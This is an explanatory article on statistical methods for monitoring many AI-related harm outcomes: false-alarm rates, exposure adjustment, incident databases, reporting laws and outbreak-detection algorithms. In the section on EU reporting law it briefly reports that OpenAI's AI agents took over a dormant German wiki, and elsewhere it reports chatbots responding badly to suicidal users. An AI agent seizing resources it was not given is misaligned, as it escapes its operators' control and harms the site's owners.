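# Controlling false alarms when monitoring many social outcomes for harm from AI

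## How false alarms accumulate when many outcomes are watched

Statistical surveillance means tracking counts or rates over time and raising an alarm when one rises above its usual level. Health departments use it to find disease outbreaks, and drug regulators use it to find side effects that trials missed. A system that looks for harm from AI would have to track a more varied set of outcomes, including deaths, fraud losses, hospital visits, jobs, and reports of AI incidents, because nobody knows in advance where harm will appear. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls for population health studies to measure exposure to AI routinely, as they already measure diet and screen time. It also compares the duties of AI developers with those of drug companies, which must keep monitoring a product after it goes on sale.

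The running example from here on is a hypothetical system that follows 200 outcome series. Each series records the counts or rates of one outcome over time, such as weekly fraud reports in one country. The system tests every series for a rise each week, which makes 10,400 tests a year. If nothing has really changed in any series and each test has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm, the system raises about 520 false alarms a year, or ten a week. At 1% it raises about 104 a year, and at 0.1% about 10.

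Those totals are averages, and they hold whether or not the series move together. Correlation only changes the timing, so false alarms come in bursts with quiet stretches between them. Burkom, Murphy and colleagues, in *Public Health Monitoring Tools for Multiple Data Streams*, give the chance of no false alarms in a round of tests on $n$ independent series as $(1-\alpha)^n$, where $\alpha$ is the false alarm probability for each series. At 5%, at least one false alarm is more likely than not with fourteen series. With 200 series, the chance of at least one in a given week is over 99.9% at the 5% threshold, 87% at 1% and 18% at 0.1%.

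When Burkom and colleagues tested detection methods for health departments, they tuned them to rates they considered practical, one alert every two, four or six weeks. That is roughly 9 to 26 alerts a year. Only the strictest of the three thresholds above gives a yearly total in that range, and that total excludes alarms triggered by real changes.

### Outcomes, repeated looks and subgroups

The number of outcomes is the most visible source of multiplicity, the statistical problem of running many tests, but repeated testing over time is another. A single series tested every week at the 5% level has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm within a year.

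That figure assumes each test uses only the new week's data. Analysts often test a running total instead, such as all complaints since a product came out, so successive tests share most of their data. The chance of a false alarm still grows with repeated testing, but more slowly. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, simulated a study that compares two groups and checked the results 100 times as the data came in. Stopping at the first result below the usual 5% threshold gave a false positive in 37.6% of the simulated studies. A procedure that remains valid under repeated checking gave false positives in 2.2%.

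The third source of false alarms is splitting the data by subgroup, place and time window. Analysts do this because population averages can hide harm to particular groups. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* warns of this, and gives as examples adolescents who form bonds with chatbots and people in crisis who turn to unregulated therapy bots, who may suffer the heaviest harm. Splitting each of the 200 series by five age groups, two sexes and ten regions produces 20,000 narrower series and just over a million tests a year. Even at the 0.1% threshold, about 1,040 of those tests would be false alarms. Testing the last week, month and quarter separately multiplies the tests again, although these windows overlap and their results are far from independent. *Sequential FDR and pFDR control under arbitrary dependence* (2024), which applies its methods to monitoring drug safety databases,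 allows for any amount of such overlap, even when every "stream" is the same data under a different hypothesis.

US health departments use a surveillance tool called ESSENCE to follow emergency visits and other health data. According to Burkom, Loschen and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic Surveillance System for the Early Notification of Community-Based Epidemics (ESSENCE)*, combinations of clinical group, age group and region can produce too many alerts "simply because of the number of tests applied". One remedy they describe is to leave the age splits out of the default alert list and bring them back at times of heightened concern. Leaving them out makes a rise confined to one age group harder to see.

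Shmueli (2005), in *Multiple Testing*, notes that false alarms also accumulate when several detection algorithms run on the same series. Each algorithm looks for a different kind of change and adds its own false alarms. Shmueli recommends investing in a few reliable data sources rather than many poor ones. This is harder to do for AI than for disease, because choosing a short list of outcomes requires some idea of which harms to expect.

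### The basic terms, worked through on one series

For the weekly fraud reports, the *baseline* is the count expected if nothing new is happening, say 100 a week. This week there are 120. The *p-value* is the probability of a count at least this high if the baseline and every other assumption in the model still hold. Under the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events, it is about 0.028, so chance alone would produce 120 or more reports in roughly three weeks out of a hundred. This does not mean there is a 97% probability that fraud has risen. Patra and Jha list this among the common misreadings. The p-value is calculated by assuming no change, so it cannot also be the probability that this assumption is true.

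An *alarm* occurs when the p-value falls below the threshold. A count of 120 triggers an alarm at a threshold of 5% but not at 1%. A *false alarm* is an alarm that occurs when the underlying rate has not changed.

Definitions of this last term vary. Shmueli gives the example of a pharmacy chain that opens a new shop, which raises medication sales although nobody is sicker. Burkom and colleagues would count the resulting alert as false, because they define a false alert as any threshold crossing unrelated to a rise in the disease. Under the narrower definition used here, the alarm is true because sales did change, though the cause is uninteresting. A stricter threshold does little to prevent such alarms, because they come from real changes rather than chance. Dealing with them requires investigating causes.

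*Power* is the probability of detecting a real change of a given size within a given time, and *detection delay* is the time from the change to the alarm. Suppose a wave of AI-written scam messages raises the true rate from 100 reports a week to 120. If the system has a 58% chance of raising an alarm in any one week, its power over one week is 58%. If the alarm comes in the third week after the rise began, the detection delay is three weeks.

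*Positive predictive value* is the share of alarms that reflect a real change. Suppose that ten of the 200 series really rise during the year and that the system, at the 1% threshold, raises one alarm for each of eight of them. It also raises about 100 false alarms, so the positive predictive value is around 7%. The value is low mostly because real changes are rare, not because the test is defective. Buehler, Hopkins and colleagues similarly note in *Framework for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems for Early Detection of Outbreaks* that the predictive value of an alarm for a bioterrorist attack stays near zero as long as such attacks are extremely unlikely.

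The *average run length* (ARL) is the expected time to the first false alarm when nothing changes. One series, tested weekly with a 1% false-alarm rate, has an ARL of 100 weeks, or nearly two years. If all 200 series are tested this way and are independent, the ARL for the whole set is just over one week. A setting that looks cautious for one series can therefore be useless for the whole system.

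The *family-wise error rate* (FWER) is the probability that at least one of a set of reported changes is false. The *false discovery rate* (FDR) is the expected share of reported changes that are false. At an FDR of 10%, a list of 20 reported changes would typically contain about two false ones. A low FWER is appropriate when a single wrong claim, such as one publicly blaming a product, does serious damage, while the FDR suits a list that staff will check.

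Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, prove that a system with a finite ARL cannot keep its FDR below 100% under every rule for choosing when to report. If nothing ever changes, a finite ARL means that a first alarm eventually comes, and everything the system reports at that moment is false. This holds even if the first alarm takes 10,000 observations on average, and a higher threshold only delays it. Any guarantee about the share of false reports therefore has to account for how long the monitoring lasts or how the reporting time is chosen.

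### What fewer false alarms cost

A stricter threshold would reduce the 520 false alarms. The table applies the three thresholds to the fraud series, with a baseline of 100 and a lasting, real rise to 120. The figures are calculated from the Poisson distribution, and the wait includes the week of the alarm.

| Threshold | False alarms a year, 200 series | Weekly fraud reports needed for an alarm | Power in one week | Average wait for the alarm |
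|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 520 | 118 | 58% | 1.7 weeks |
| 1% | about 104 | 125 | 34% | 3.0 weeks |
| 0.1% | about 10 | 133 | 13% | 7.8 weeks |

Moving from the loosest threshold to the strictest removes about 510 false alarms a year but adds about six weeks of undetected fraud. This trade-off exists because ordinary and bad weeks can produce the same counts. Some weeks reach 120 when the true rate is 100, and some fall to 100 when the true rate is 120, so any threshold that flags fewer ordinary weeks also misses more bad ones.

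*An integer-valued time series model for multivariate surveillance* (2018) reports the same pattern for disease outbreaks. For a small outbreak, the detection rate was 89% at a 10% threshold, 80% at 5% and around 55% at 1%. For a larger outbreak, it was still 98.5% at the 1% threshold. A stricter threshold therefore mainly reduces detection of modest rises, which would include a harm that adds a few per cent to a common outcome.

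The trade-off between sensitivity and predictive value is fixed only for a given method and given data, though. Buehler and colleagues note that adding a type of data or using a better algorithm can improve sensitivity without lowering predictive value. In the 2018 study, a model that accounted for correlation between series gave consistently fewer false alarms than separate models for each series, because the separate models' prediction intervals were too narrow. Most methods for monitoring many series are designed to improve the trade-off in this way.

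### From raw data to an investigation

The monitoring methods come from older fields. *Statistical methods for the prospective detection of infectious disease outbreaks* (Unkel, Farrington and colleagues, 2011) traces many of them to factory quality control. Shewhart's control chart of 1931 signals when a measurement strays too far from its target, and Page's chart of 1954 adds up small deviations and signals when the total is large enough. Epidemiologists adapted both to disease counts, and some outbreak systems now follow several thousand series. Vaccine and drug safety contributed tests for reports that accumulate after a product is released. These methods have only recently been applied to AI harms. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) separates a background level of AI incidents from surges, as epidemiologists do with infections, and describes its framework as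 exploratory.

Monitoring follows much the same steps in every field, starting with cleaning the raw records. ESSENCE removes duplicates, updates old entries and sorts free text into groups, so that a patient who complains of "nausea" counts towards gastrointestinal illness. Incident reports about AI need similar sorting, and a mistake at this stage can create a false rise or hide a real one before any test is run.

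A model then uses past data to predict the current week's baseline, the count expected if nothing new is happening. The system converts the gap between the observed count and the prediction into a score, often a p-value, and compares it with the threshold. All the alarm counts above assume that these scores are accurate. *Prospective Detection of Outbreaks* (Allévius and Höhle, 2018) shows how easily they can be wrong. A popular rule raises an alarm when a count exceeds the recent average by three standard deviations, which should give a false alarm probability of 0.13%. With only seven past observations to estimate the average and the spread, the true figure is 1.55%, even for well-behaved data. In the 200-series system, that means about 160 false alarms a year instead of the expected 14.

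Staff can seldom investigate every alarm, so the alarms need sorting. The English laboratory surveillance system, which covered many hundreds of organisms, passed on only a manageable number of alarms each week, ranked by p-value.

In the last step, someone investigates the alarm by checking for data errors, looking at other sources and deciding whether the rise is real and worth acting on. Buehler and colleagues state that a statistical deviation can trigger an investigation but does not by itself define an outbreak, and Burkom and colleagues report that successful ESSENCE users do not base public health responses on alerts alone. Buehler and colleagues also measure timeliness from the first exposure to the start of an intervention. By that measure, raising the alarm a week sooner helps little if the records behind it arrive three months late.

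## Incident reports, official statistics and measures of AI use

The outcome series for such a system could come from official statistics, legally required reports, figures that AI companies publish, or databases of news stories. These sources differ mainly in who decides whether an event counts.

News-based databases include only incidents that journalists chose to report. Two of the best known are the AI Incident Database, to which volunteers submit articles, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. In mid-2026 the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026). The OECD monitor held 9,218 incidents, plus 5,312 "hazards", meaning events that could plausibly have led to harm.

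Much of that gap comes from how the two count incidents. Human editors at the AI Incident Database merge all articles about one event into one entry. 123 named contributors sent in 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions, so a few busy volunteers could change the monthly count on their own. The OECD monitor takes clusters of articles from a news platform and uses language models to pick out the incidents. It groups articles within a rolling four-day window, so it can count a case again if the case returns to the news months later, such as when a lawsuit begins.

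An event reaches either database only if someone notices the harm, recognises that AI played a part, keeps a record and tells somebody, and if the database then picks up the story and finds it within scope. Mengesha and colleagues expect a shocking answer from an American chatbot to meet all these conditions. They expect harm from a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English to be missed. Harm without an identifiable event never enters the databases. A tracker at MIT uses a language model to sort the AI Incident Database into 13 types of harm with five levels of severity, and MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* acknowledges that this misses harms such as job losses, which build up across many events. The sorting also produces up to 65 series from one small database. One incident can count under several types of harm, so false alarms in these series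 would tend to occur together.

When reporting is mandatory, whether an incident gets recorded depends less on chance. California requires companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their total autonomous miles every year. Almost no other AI harm has comparable records of both incidents and use.

Company disclosures can cover harms that journalists can't count. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. But the company chooses what to publish and when, and a single figure can't show whether the rate is changing.

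Official statistics on deaths, hospital visits, crime and jobs cover whole populations and include events whether or not anyone suspects AI, so they are the best place to look for diffuse or unexpected harm. But they don't record whether AI was involved. Mengesha and colleagues had the same problem with industry data when they tried to count AI-enabled data breaches at large financial firms, because no source recorded whether the attackers had used AI. In Verizon's yearly breach report, the count of breaches at large financial firms also fell from 117 to 50 while the total for the sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Mengesha and colleagues attributed the fall to noise and changes in who contributed data, not to fewer attacks.

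The two databases and the MIT tracker all start from events that someone has already connected with harm from AI. None of them scans official statistics for such harm.

### Growing use can raise an alarm by itself

A count of incident reports is roughly a product of three factors:

$$\text{expected reports} = \text{uses} \times \text{harm per use} \times \text{share of harms reported}$$

Suppose people use a product 10 million times a week, one use in 10,000 causes harm, and one in ten harms is reported. The expected count is 100 reports a week, the same as the baseline of the fraud series in the running example.

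Suppose use grows by 2.3% a week while harm per use and reporting stay the same. This is about 3.3-fold growth in a year, which is what Mengesha and colleagues estimate for self-driving miles in the United States between 2024 and 2025. After eight weeks the expected count is 120, the same level that represented a wave of AI-written scams in the running example. After 13 weeks it is 135, and the chance of an alarm that week is 57% even at the strictest threshold of 0.1%. After half a year there is an alarm almost every week.

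These alarms reflect a real increase in the number of people harmed, but they would mislead anyone who took them as a sign that the product had become more dangerous. A rise in the share of harms reported is worse, because it raises the count without any extra harm. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reports that entries in the AI Incident Database grew by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 already exceeded the total for 2024. Daniel Atherton, an editor of the database, told Booth that part of the rise reflects closer media scrutiny of AI.

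Dividing the number of reports by exposure, the amount of use from which harm could arise, removes the effect of changes in use. US regulators received 537 reports of crashes involving self-driving systems in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Testing the 2025 figure against a fixed baseline of 537 would trigger an alarm at any sensible threshold. But Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the cars drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so the rate fell from 9.4 to about 5.5 reports per million miles. At the 2024 rate, the 2025 mileage would have produced about 1,760 reports.

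The 2025 mileage is an estimate. It scales up the mileage milestones announced by Waymo, the largest operator, using a guess at Waymo's share of all miles (the average of 49% and 68%). Using 68% throughout gives about 137 million miles and a rate of 7.5. The rate would not have fallen if the cars had driven only about 108 million miles, so there was an improvement even if the mileage estimate is fairly far off.

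Few harms have an exposure measure this good. For chatbots, user figures are published only occasionally. ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users in January 2024, 300 million a year later and about 850 million in December 2025. Surveys give some information about how people use chatbots. One from December 2025 found that 32% of US adults had used a chatbot for health information, twice the share in 2024. A poor exposure measure can also hide a harm, because if the measure grows faster than actual use, a product that is becoming more dangerous can appear to be getting safer.

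Even with a perfect measure of AI use, the number of reports per use depends on both how often use causes harm and how willing people are to report it. Separating the two requires a source with a stable reporting rule.

### Media reports set against mandatory ones

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* uses California's collision records to check how closely media-based counts follow events on the road. It compares 75 self-driving incidents from the AI Incident Database, dated from July 2014 to February 2025, with the collisions that companies had to report from January 2019 onwards.

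The two monthly series are only weakly correlated, at 0.123 on a scale where 0 means no correlation and 1 means perfect correlation. Shifting one series by up to six months, to allow for slow reporting, raises the correlation to at most 0.199, and none of these shifts produces a statistically significant result.

The study also assigns each month to one of six phases, borrowed from the way health agencies describe epidemics. They run from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rare occurrence", "rapid expansion" and "endemic and unmitigated" to two phases in which safeguards hold the harm down. A month's phase depends on how high the count is and whether it is rising. The media series and the mandatory series put a month in the same phase 15.3% of the time, when chance alone would give 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, a score that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for full agreement, is 0.062. (The study gives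 the shared period as 85 months, although the dates it states span only 74, so one of the two is wrong.)

A change-point algorithm, which divides a series into periods with different average levels, found three changes in the media series and five in the mandatory one. Two of these, in February 2021 and November 2024, appeared in both series. The mandatory series' other three changes, in April 2020, December 2021 and August 2023, did not appear in the media series.

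News coverage of incidents can rise while the incidents themselves become rarer, as happened with Cruise, a self-driving car company. In October 2023 one of its cars struck and dragged a pedestrian, and the company suspended operations. Its reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none, but the level of risk in the media series rose because the story drew so much coverage. A system monitoring the news count would have raised an alarm just as the cars stopped operating.

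The match is poor partly because the database records few self-driving incidents. Monthly counts range from zero to four, and 57% of months have none. The monthly mean is 0.62 and the variance is 0.75. For independent events the variance equals the mean, so chance accounts for roughly five sixths of the variation. Even if the true rate of media incidents followed the collisions exactly, the correlation could hardly exceed 0.4. The two sources also count different events, since the mandatory reports include minor bumps in California and the database includes notable events from elsewhere. The correlation of 0.123 means that the media count cannot stand in for a collision count, but it does not prove that journalists report self-driving accidents at random.

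Adjusting for miles driven is less informative here than in the national crash data. The study's California mileage records cover 23.4 million miles from December 2020 to November 2024, a period with 39 incidents in the database. The rate per mile declined, which the study treats as evidence that more driving, rather than worse driving, explains the incident count. But the decline could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27), and some of the 39 incidents happened outside California, while the mileage is only from within the state.

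The study concludes that statistics alone cannot determine the phase and that experts should decide, using the statistics as one input. As an example, it uses individual incident reports to identify Waymo's first recorded incident in February 2016, Cruise's arrival in June 2022 and its exit in October 2023. This approach is sensible and close to what outbreak investigators do. However, the example does little to test it, because the study does not report a panel making such judgements without knowing the answers.

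### A break in the deepfake record

Deepfakes (fabricated video, images or audio of real people) have no mandatory record to check against. The same study analyses 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025 and models the effects of use and media attention to try to remove them.

The study measures exposure by the number of "stars", a kind of bookmark, that users of the code-sharing site GitHub gave to eight deepfake tools. Each star loses half its weight every 24 months. The study uses Google searches for "deepfake" to measure media attention. A regression model predicts each month's incidents from these two measures and a time trend, and the change-point algorithm then looks for shifts in the gap between the actual and predicted counts. The main shift it finds is in March 2022. For 43 months from then, incidents were on average higher than the model predicted. The raw count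 did not surge until 2023, so the study presents the earlier shift as visible only in the adjusted data.

The study links the break to the release of two face-swapping tools, Roop and FaceFusion. But both first appeared in 2023, more than a year after the March 2022 break, so they cannot have caused it. Their release dates fit the surge in the raw count much better.

The date also changes with the study's settings. When the study halves the weight of old stars every six or twelve months, the main break moves to February 2022. In the same check, the original 24-month setting gives September 2021. A setting that allows more breaks puts the start of the high period in January 2023. It also shows the adjusted level back near its long-run average from February 2025. Incidents were then at their highest, 13.2 a month, but the star count had grown so fast that the adjusted level fell. The study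 calls the shift irreversible but acknowledges that it cannot tell whether the risk returned to normal or the exposure measure grew faster than the risk.

The regression has a parameter for how much counts vary beyond chance, and the choice of its value bears directly on false alarms. The data fitted best at 0.5, but the study used 1.5 because the lower value left the gaps too smooth for the change-point algorithm. The study reports that the rise from a low to a high level appears at every value it tried, which is reassuring about the rise but not about its date. The model also used the whole record up to September 2025. A live system in March 2022 would have had less than one incident a month, so it could hardly have raised the alarm then.

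Such small numbers also undermine the study's tests of policies. It compares the adjusted level in the three months before and after various events, correcting for the number of tests. It finds a large and significant improvement after TikTok changed its policy in August 2020, and a significant deterioration after a Facebook competition to detect deepfakes in December 2019. At that time the database gained 0.2 or 0.3 deepfake incidents a month, so a three-month window held about one, and correcting for multiple tests cannot make up for so little data.

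Firm statements still attract attention. In a blog post in early 2026, the AI Incident Database described deepfake fraud as a default business model. Four days later, the Guardian reported this claim as the finding of a study.

### Fixing the question before counting

Mengesha and colleagues try to avoid some of these problems by deciding what to count before anyone looks at the data. Their monitoring questions specify who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which event counts as harm, and over what period. In their main example, what is at risk is conversations between US users and chatbots. The exposure is the user seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, the harm is the chatbot encouraging these or failing to discourage them, and the period is a calendar year.

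The analyst then estimates the harm and the exposure in two successive periods, and grades the evidence. Direct measurement by an authoritative source, such as official crash filings, ranks highest. Estimates pieced together from partial sources rank second, and expert judgement ranks third. If the experts' plausible range spans more than a factor of a hundred, or they cannot agree, the analyst abstains.

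The trends in exposure and in harm per exposure together place a harm on one of four trajectories. A harm is *escalating* if harm per exposure rises while exposure grows or holds steady. It is *mitigating* if exposure grows while harm per exposure falls or holds steady, *concentrating* if exposure falls but harm per exposure rises, and *receding* if neither is growing. It is *unclassifiable* if the estimates cannot support any of these labels. The labels do not measure scale, so a mitigating harm can still be large and growing in total.

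For the chatbot question, the sources disagree wildly.

| Source | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD monitor, individual cases without duplicates | 1 | 4 | 4-fold |
| AI Incident Database, all matching entries | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 | at least 5,000-fold |
| Estimate from company and web-traffic figures | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7-fold |

The middle row is based on only 2 matching entries from 2024 and 12 from 2025. A language model read the entries and assigned each a range for the number of victims. Nearly all of the 2025 total comes from two entries, one about OpenAI's statement on users with signs of suicidal thoughts and one about chatbot personas on several platforms that seemed designed to promote harm. Six of the other ten describe individual people. An automatic system that tracked this total would therefore have reported a very large increase in harm in 2025,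 largely because OpenAI had published a statistic.

The bottom row counts conversations instead of injured people, and it depends on several assumptions. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the number of people in the United States using any chatbot each week rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. They apply OpenAI's 0.15% to all of these users, which gives 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They then multiply by the share of bad responses, also from OpenAI: 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. Exposure tripled while harm grew 1.7-fold, so they classify the harm as mitigating, with medium confidence. Assuming the harm figures could be off by a factor of two and the exposure figures by a factor of 1.5, they give that label a probability of 59%, compared with 10% for escalating and 32% for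 unclassifiable.

The harm estimate is the exposure estimate times OpenAI's share of bad responses, so all of the improvement comes from that share. OpenAI measured it on deliberately difficult conversations, and Mengesha and colleagues apply it to every competitor. As of May 2026, Google had released no comparable figures for Gemini, the second most used chatbot. Companion chatbots such as Character.AI, which are popular with teenagers and built to agree with their users, may well behave differently.

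Comparing whole years also hides changes within a year. On the same assumptions, bad responses would have risen with use until July 2025, then fallen by about four fifths by December as OpenAI replaced and updated its default model, but a yearly comparison shows only a rise. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier cannot detect a reversal within a period. Monthly figures could show one if companies published them.

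Their method works poorly for deliberate misuse, because attackers do not report what they do and failed attacks leave no record. They could not classify AI-enabled cyberattacks or deepfake scams. For voice-cloning fraud, they got a result only by measuring exposure across a broad population instead of among the people fraudsters had targeted. They also say that the method cannot be used to discover new kinds of harm, since the analyst has to name the harm first. It is therefore better suited to investigating an alarm than to monitoring 200 outcomes for unexpected changes, which requires a method that does not need a separate question for each outcome.

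### What the law requires companies to report

New reporting laws could eventually provide steadier data than news reports do. The EU's AI Act is the most extensive of these laws. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. Article 72 requires them to monitor their systems after release under a written plan, but does not specify how to analyse the data.

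The EU's 2026 amendments to the Act entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The official text on EUR-Lex gives the European Commission until 2 September 2027 to adopt guidance and a template for the monitoring plans. It also redirects some incident reports to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. These reports cover high-risk systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with some exceptions, or that form part of a very large online platform or search engine.

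The same amendments postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring. The rules for AI in products already covered by EU safety law are postponed until August 2028. The postponement covers the first three sections of Chapter III, which do not include Articles 72 and 73. But the rules that define a high-risk system are among those postponed, so a steady flow of reports before December 2027 looks unlikely. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* says that on 26 September 2025 the Commission published draft guidance on what to report.

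Article 55 separately requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". OpenAI filed such a report in 2026, after its AI agents took over a dormant German wiki. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, argues that the event did not clearly meet the legal definition, since nobody died and no critical infrastructure failed. So even a mandatory count depends partly on how cautious each company is. Hennis also notes that the EU's voluntary code of practice for these models uses information on near misses, which the Act does not mention. Near misses would make a denser series than serious incidents, but the companies hold those records.

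The American laws are narrower. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, apply to a few developers of the most advanced models. Their reporting rules cover catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model. Mengesha and colleagues note that neither law requires the reports to be made public. As of May 2026, they knew of no other jurisdiction with mandatory reporting specific to AI.

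Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, object that the New York law selects models by the computing power and money spent on training them. These are poor measures of what an AI agent can do once someone gives it tools and autonomy. Developers also cannot report what happens to open models that other people download and run, because they cannot see it. Matias and Zhang want the duty to report to extend to everyone in the supply chain, with common standards for what counts as an incident. Without them, two companies that had the same incidents could file very different numbers of reports.

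These reports are hard to use in a statistical system because they are few and confidential. Each incident is grave enough to deserve its own investigation, even if the number of incidents is not unusual. The EU does not require its authorities to pool or publish the reports, so outsiders cannot build a data series from them. The regulator's own information also seems incomplete. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic in November 2026 how many safety incidents had occurred.

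## Estimating the normal level of each outcome

An error in the baseline of any series carries over into every p-value computed from that baseline. Methods that correct for multiple testing take the p-values as given, so they cannot fix the error.

The thresholds depend on the spread of the counts as well as their average. Those in the running example came from the Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. Real counts usually vary more than that, which statisticians call *overdispersion*, because one scam campaign can produce many victims at once and one news story can prompt many people to file a report.

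Suppose the fraud series still averages 100 reports a week but has a variance of 300. The table shows how often ordinary weeks would then reach the Poisson limits. The calculations use the negative binomial distribution, a common choice for overdispersed counts.

| Intended false alarm rate | Poisson limit | Actual false alarm rate | False alarms a year, 200 series |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 118 | 16% | about 1,600 |
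| 1% | 125 | 8% | about 880 |
| 0.1% | 133 | 3.8% | about 400 |

A stricter threshold increases the relative error. At a 5% threshold, the system raises three times as many false alarms as it should, and at 0.1% it raises nearly forty times as many. The Bonferroni correction, a standard remedy for multiple testing, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 200 series, it should limit the chance of any false alarm in a given week to 5%, but with the wrong variance that chance is about 99%.

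The correct 0.1% limit for these data is about 162. If the true mean rose from 100 to 120, the weekly count would reach that limit in only 2% of weeks. Under the Poisson model, the expected detection rate was 13%, so the wrong variance also made the system look more sensitive than it was.

Overdispersion is common. Enki, Noufaily and colleagues (2013) examined 20 years of laboratory reports in *Automated Biosurveillance Data from England and Wales, 1991–2011*. The variance exceeded the mean for 59% of the 2,254 organisms they modelled, and the excess tended to be larger for the more common organisms. For about half of the 1,001 organisms they studied more closely, the variance grew faster than the mean. A series whose counts triple may therefore need a new estimate of its spread as well as its level.

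### The historical limits method

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has used a simple baseline called the historical limits method since 1989. It compares the total for the latest four weeks with 15 earlier totals. These are the totals for the same four weeks, the four weeks before and the four weeks after, in each of the previous five years. Levin-Rector and colleagues' technical appendix gives the rule for an alarm as

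$$\frac{X_0}{\mu} > 1 + \frac{2\sigma}{\mu}$$

where $X_0$ is the current total, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the 15 earlier totals. This is the same as asking whether $X_0$ exceeds $\mu + 2\sigma$. In the overdispersed fraud series, a four-week total averages 400 with a standard deviation of about 35, so an alarm requires about 470 reports. The method allows for seasons because it only looks at the same time of year.

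If the totals follow a normal distribution, about 2.3% of ordinary periods should be more than two standard deviations above the mean. Estimating the mean and standard deviation from only 15 values raises the figure to about 3.7%. Allévius and Höhle found a more severe case of the same problem with seven values.

New York City's health department applied the method to about 70 diseases, for the whole city, its five boroughs and 42 neighbourhoods. It produced so many alarms that staff dismissed them without investigating. Levin-Rector, Wilson and colleagues (2015), in *Refining Historical Limits Method to Improve Disease Cluster Detection, New York City*, found four faults in the baseline:

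- Current counts included cases still under investigation, while past counts left out the cases that investigators had ruled out. The current figure was therefore too high from the start.
- Some diseases had been rising or falling for years, so the five-year average was out of date.
- Past outbreaks inflated the baseline and hid new ones.
- The latest weeks were incomplete because reports arrived late.

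The department began counting nearly all reports in both periods, whatever their status. It removed linear trends from the past data and replaced any four-week total more than four standard deviations above average with the average for the same weeks in other years. It also reanalysed each period on the next four Mondays as more reports came in. It cut the list to 35 diseases and let staff require more cases before a neighbourhood could trigger an alarm.

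Over 12 weeks in 2013, the old version would have raised 134 alarms for those 35 diseases, and the new one raised 74. Of the old version's alarms, 47 came from neighbourhoods with too few cases to interest staff, 21 from cases still under investigation, and three from rising trends. The new version also raised 20 alarms that the old one missed, 17 of them because of the repeated analyses.

Levin-Rector and colleagues report that none of the 74 alarms was false, but they counted an alarm as true unless a known fault in the baseline explained it. A better sign is that the new version still detected an important cluster. In one week in June, the old version would have raised 16 alarms and the new one raised five. Both versions detected a cluster of 11 cases of campylobacteriosis, a gut infection, in one neighbourhood. Eight of the patients were young children from Chinese-speaking families,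 and five of these children had links to two live-poultry markets.

### The Farrington algorithm and its revision

The laboratory surveillance system for England and Wales used a regression method, the Farrington algorithm, for more than twenty years. Enki, Garthwaite and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for the Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks*, describe its steps:

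1. Take the counts for the same week of the year and the three weeks on either side, in each of the past five years. This gives 35 counts.
2. Fit a regression in which the logarithm of the expected count follows a straight line over time, $\log \mu_t = \theta + \beta t$. The variance is $\phi\mu_t$, where $\phi$ measures overdispersion. Statisticians call this a quasi-Poisson model. Drop the trend $\beta$ if it is not significant at the 5% level.
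3. Give less weight to past weeks with unusually high counts, since they may have been outbreaks, and fit the model again.
4. Extend the model to the current week to get its expected count $\hat\mu_0$, and calculate an upper limit $U$.
5. Score the current count $y_0$ as $(y_0 - \hat\mu_0)/(U - \hat\mu_0)$. Flag the series if the score is at least 1 and the past four weeks contain at least five cases.

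The upper limit in step 4 is

$$U = \hat\mu_0\left(1 + \frac{2z_\alpha}{3\hat\mu_0}\sqrt{\hat\phi\hat\mu_0 + \operatorname{var}(\hat\mu_0)}\right)^{3/2}$$

$z_\alpha$ sets how strict the limit is, and is 2.58 for the usual false alarm rate of 0.5%. Under the square root, $\hat\phi\hat\mu_0$ is the ordinary variation between weeks and $\operatorname{var}(\hat\mu_0)$ is the uncertainty in the baseline. The power of 3/2 allows for the skewness of counts. For the fraud series, with an expected count of 100 and $\phi = 3$, the limit is about 148 if the baseline is known exactly. With $\phi = 1$, as in a Poisson model, it would be 127. A count of 120 scores 0.42 against the higher limit, so it does not trigger an alarm.

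Noufaily, Enki and colleagues (2012), in *An Improved Algorithm for Outbreak Detection in Multiple Surveillance Systems*, concluded that the algorithm raised too many false alarms, mainly because it used too few past weeks and discounted high counts too readily. The algorithm gave less weight to any week more than one standard deviation above the fitted value. If the deviations are roughly normal, about 16% of ordinary weeks are that high. Discounting them lowers the expected count and the estimate of $\phi$, which lowers the limit.

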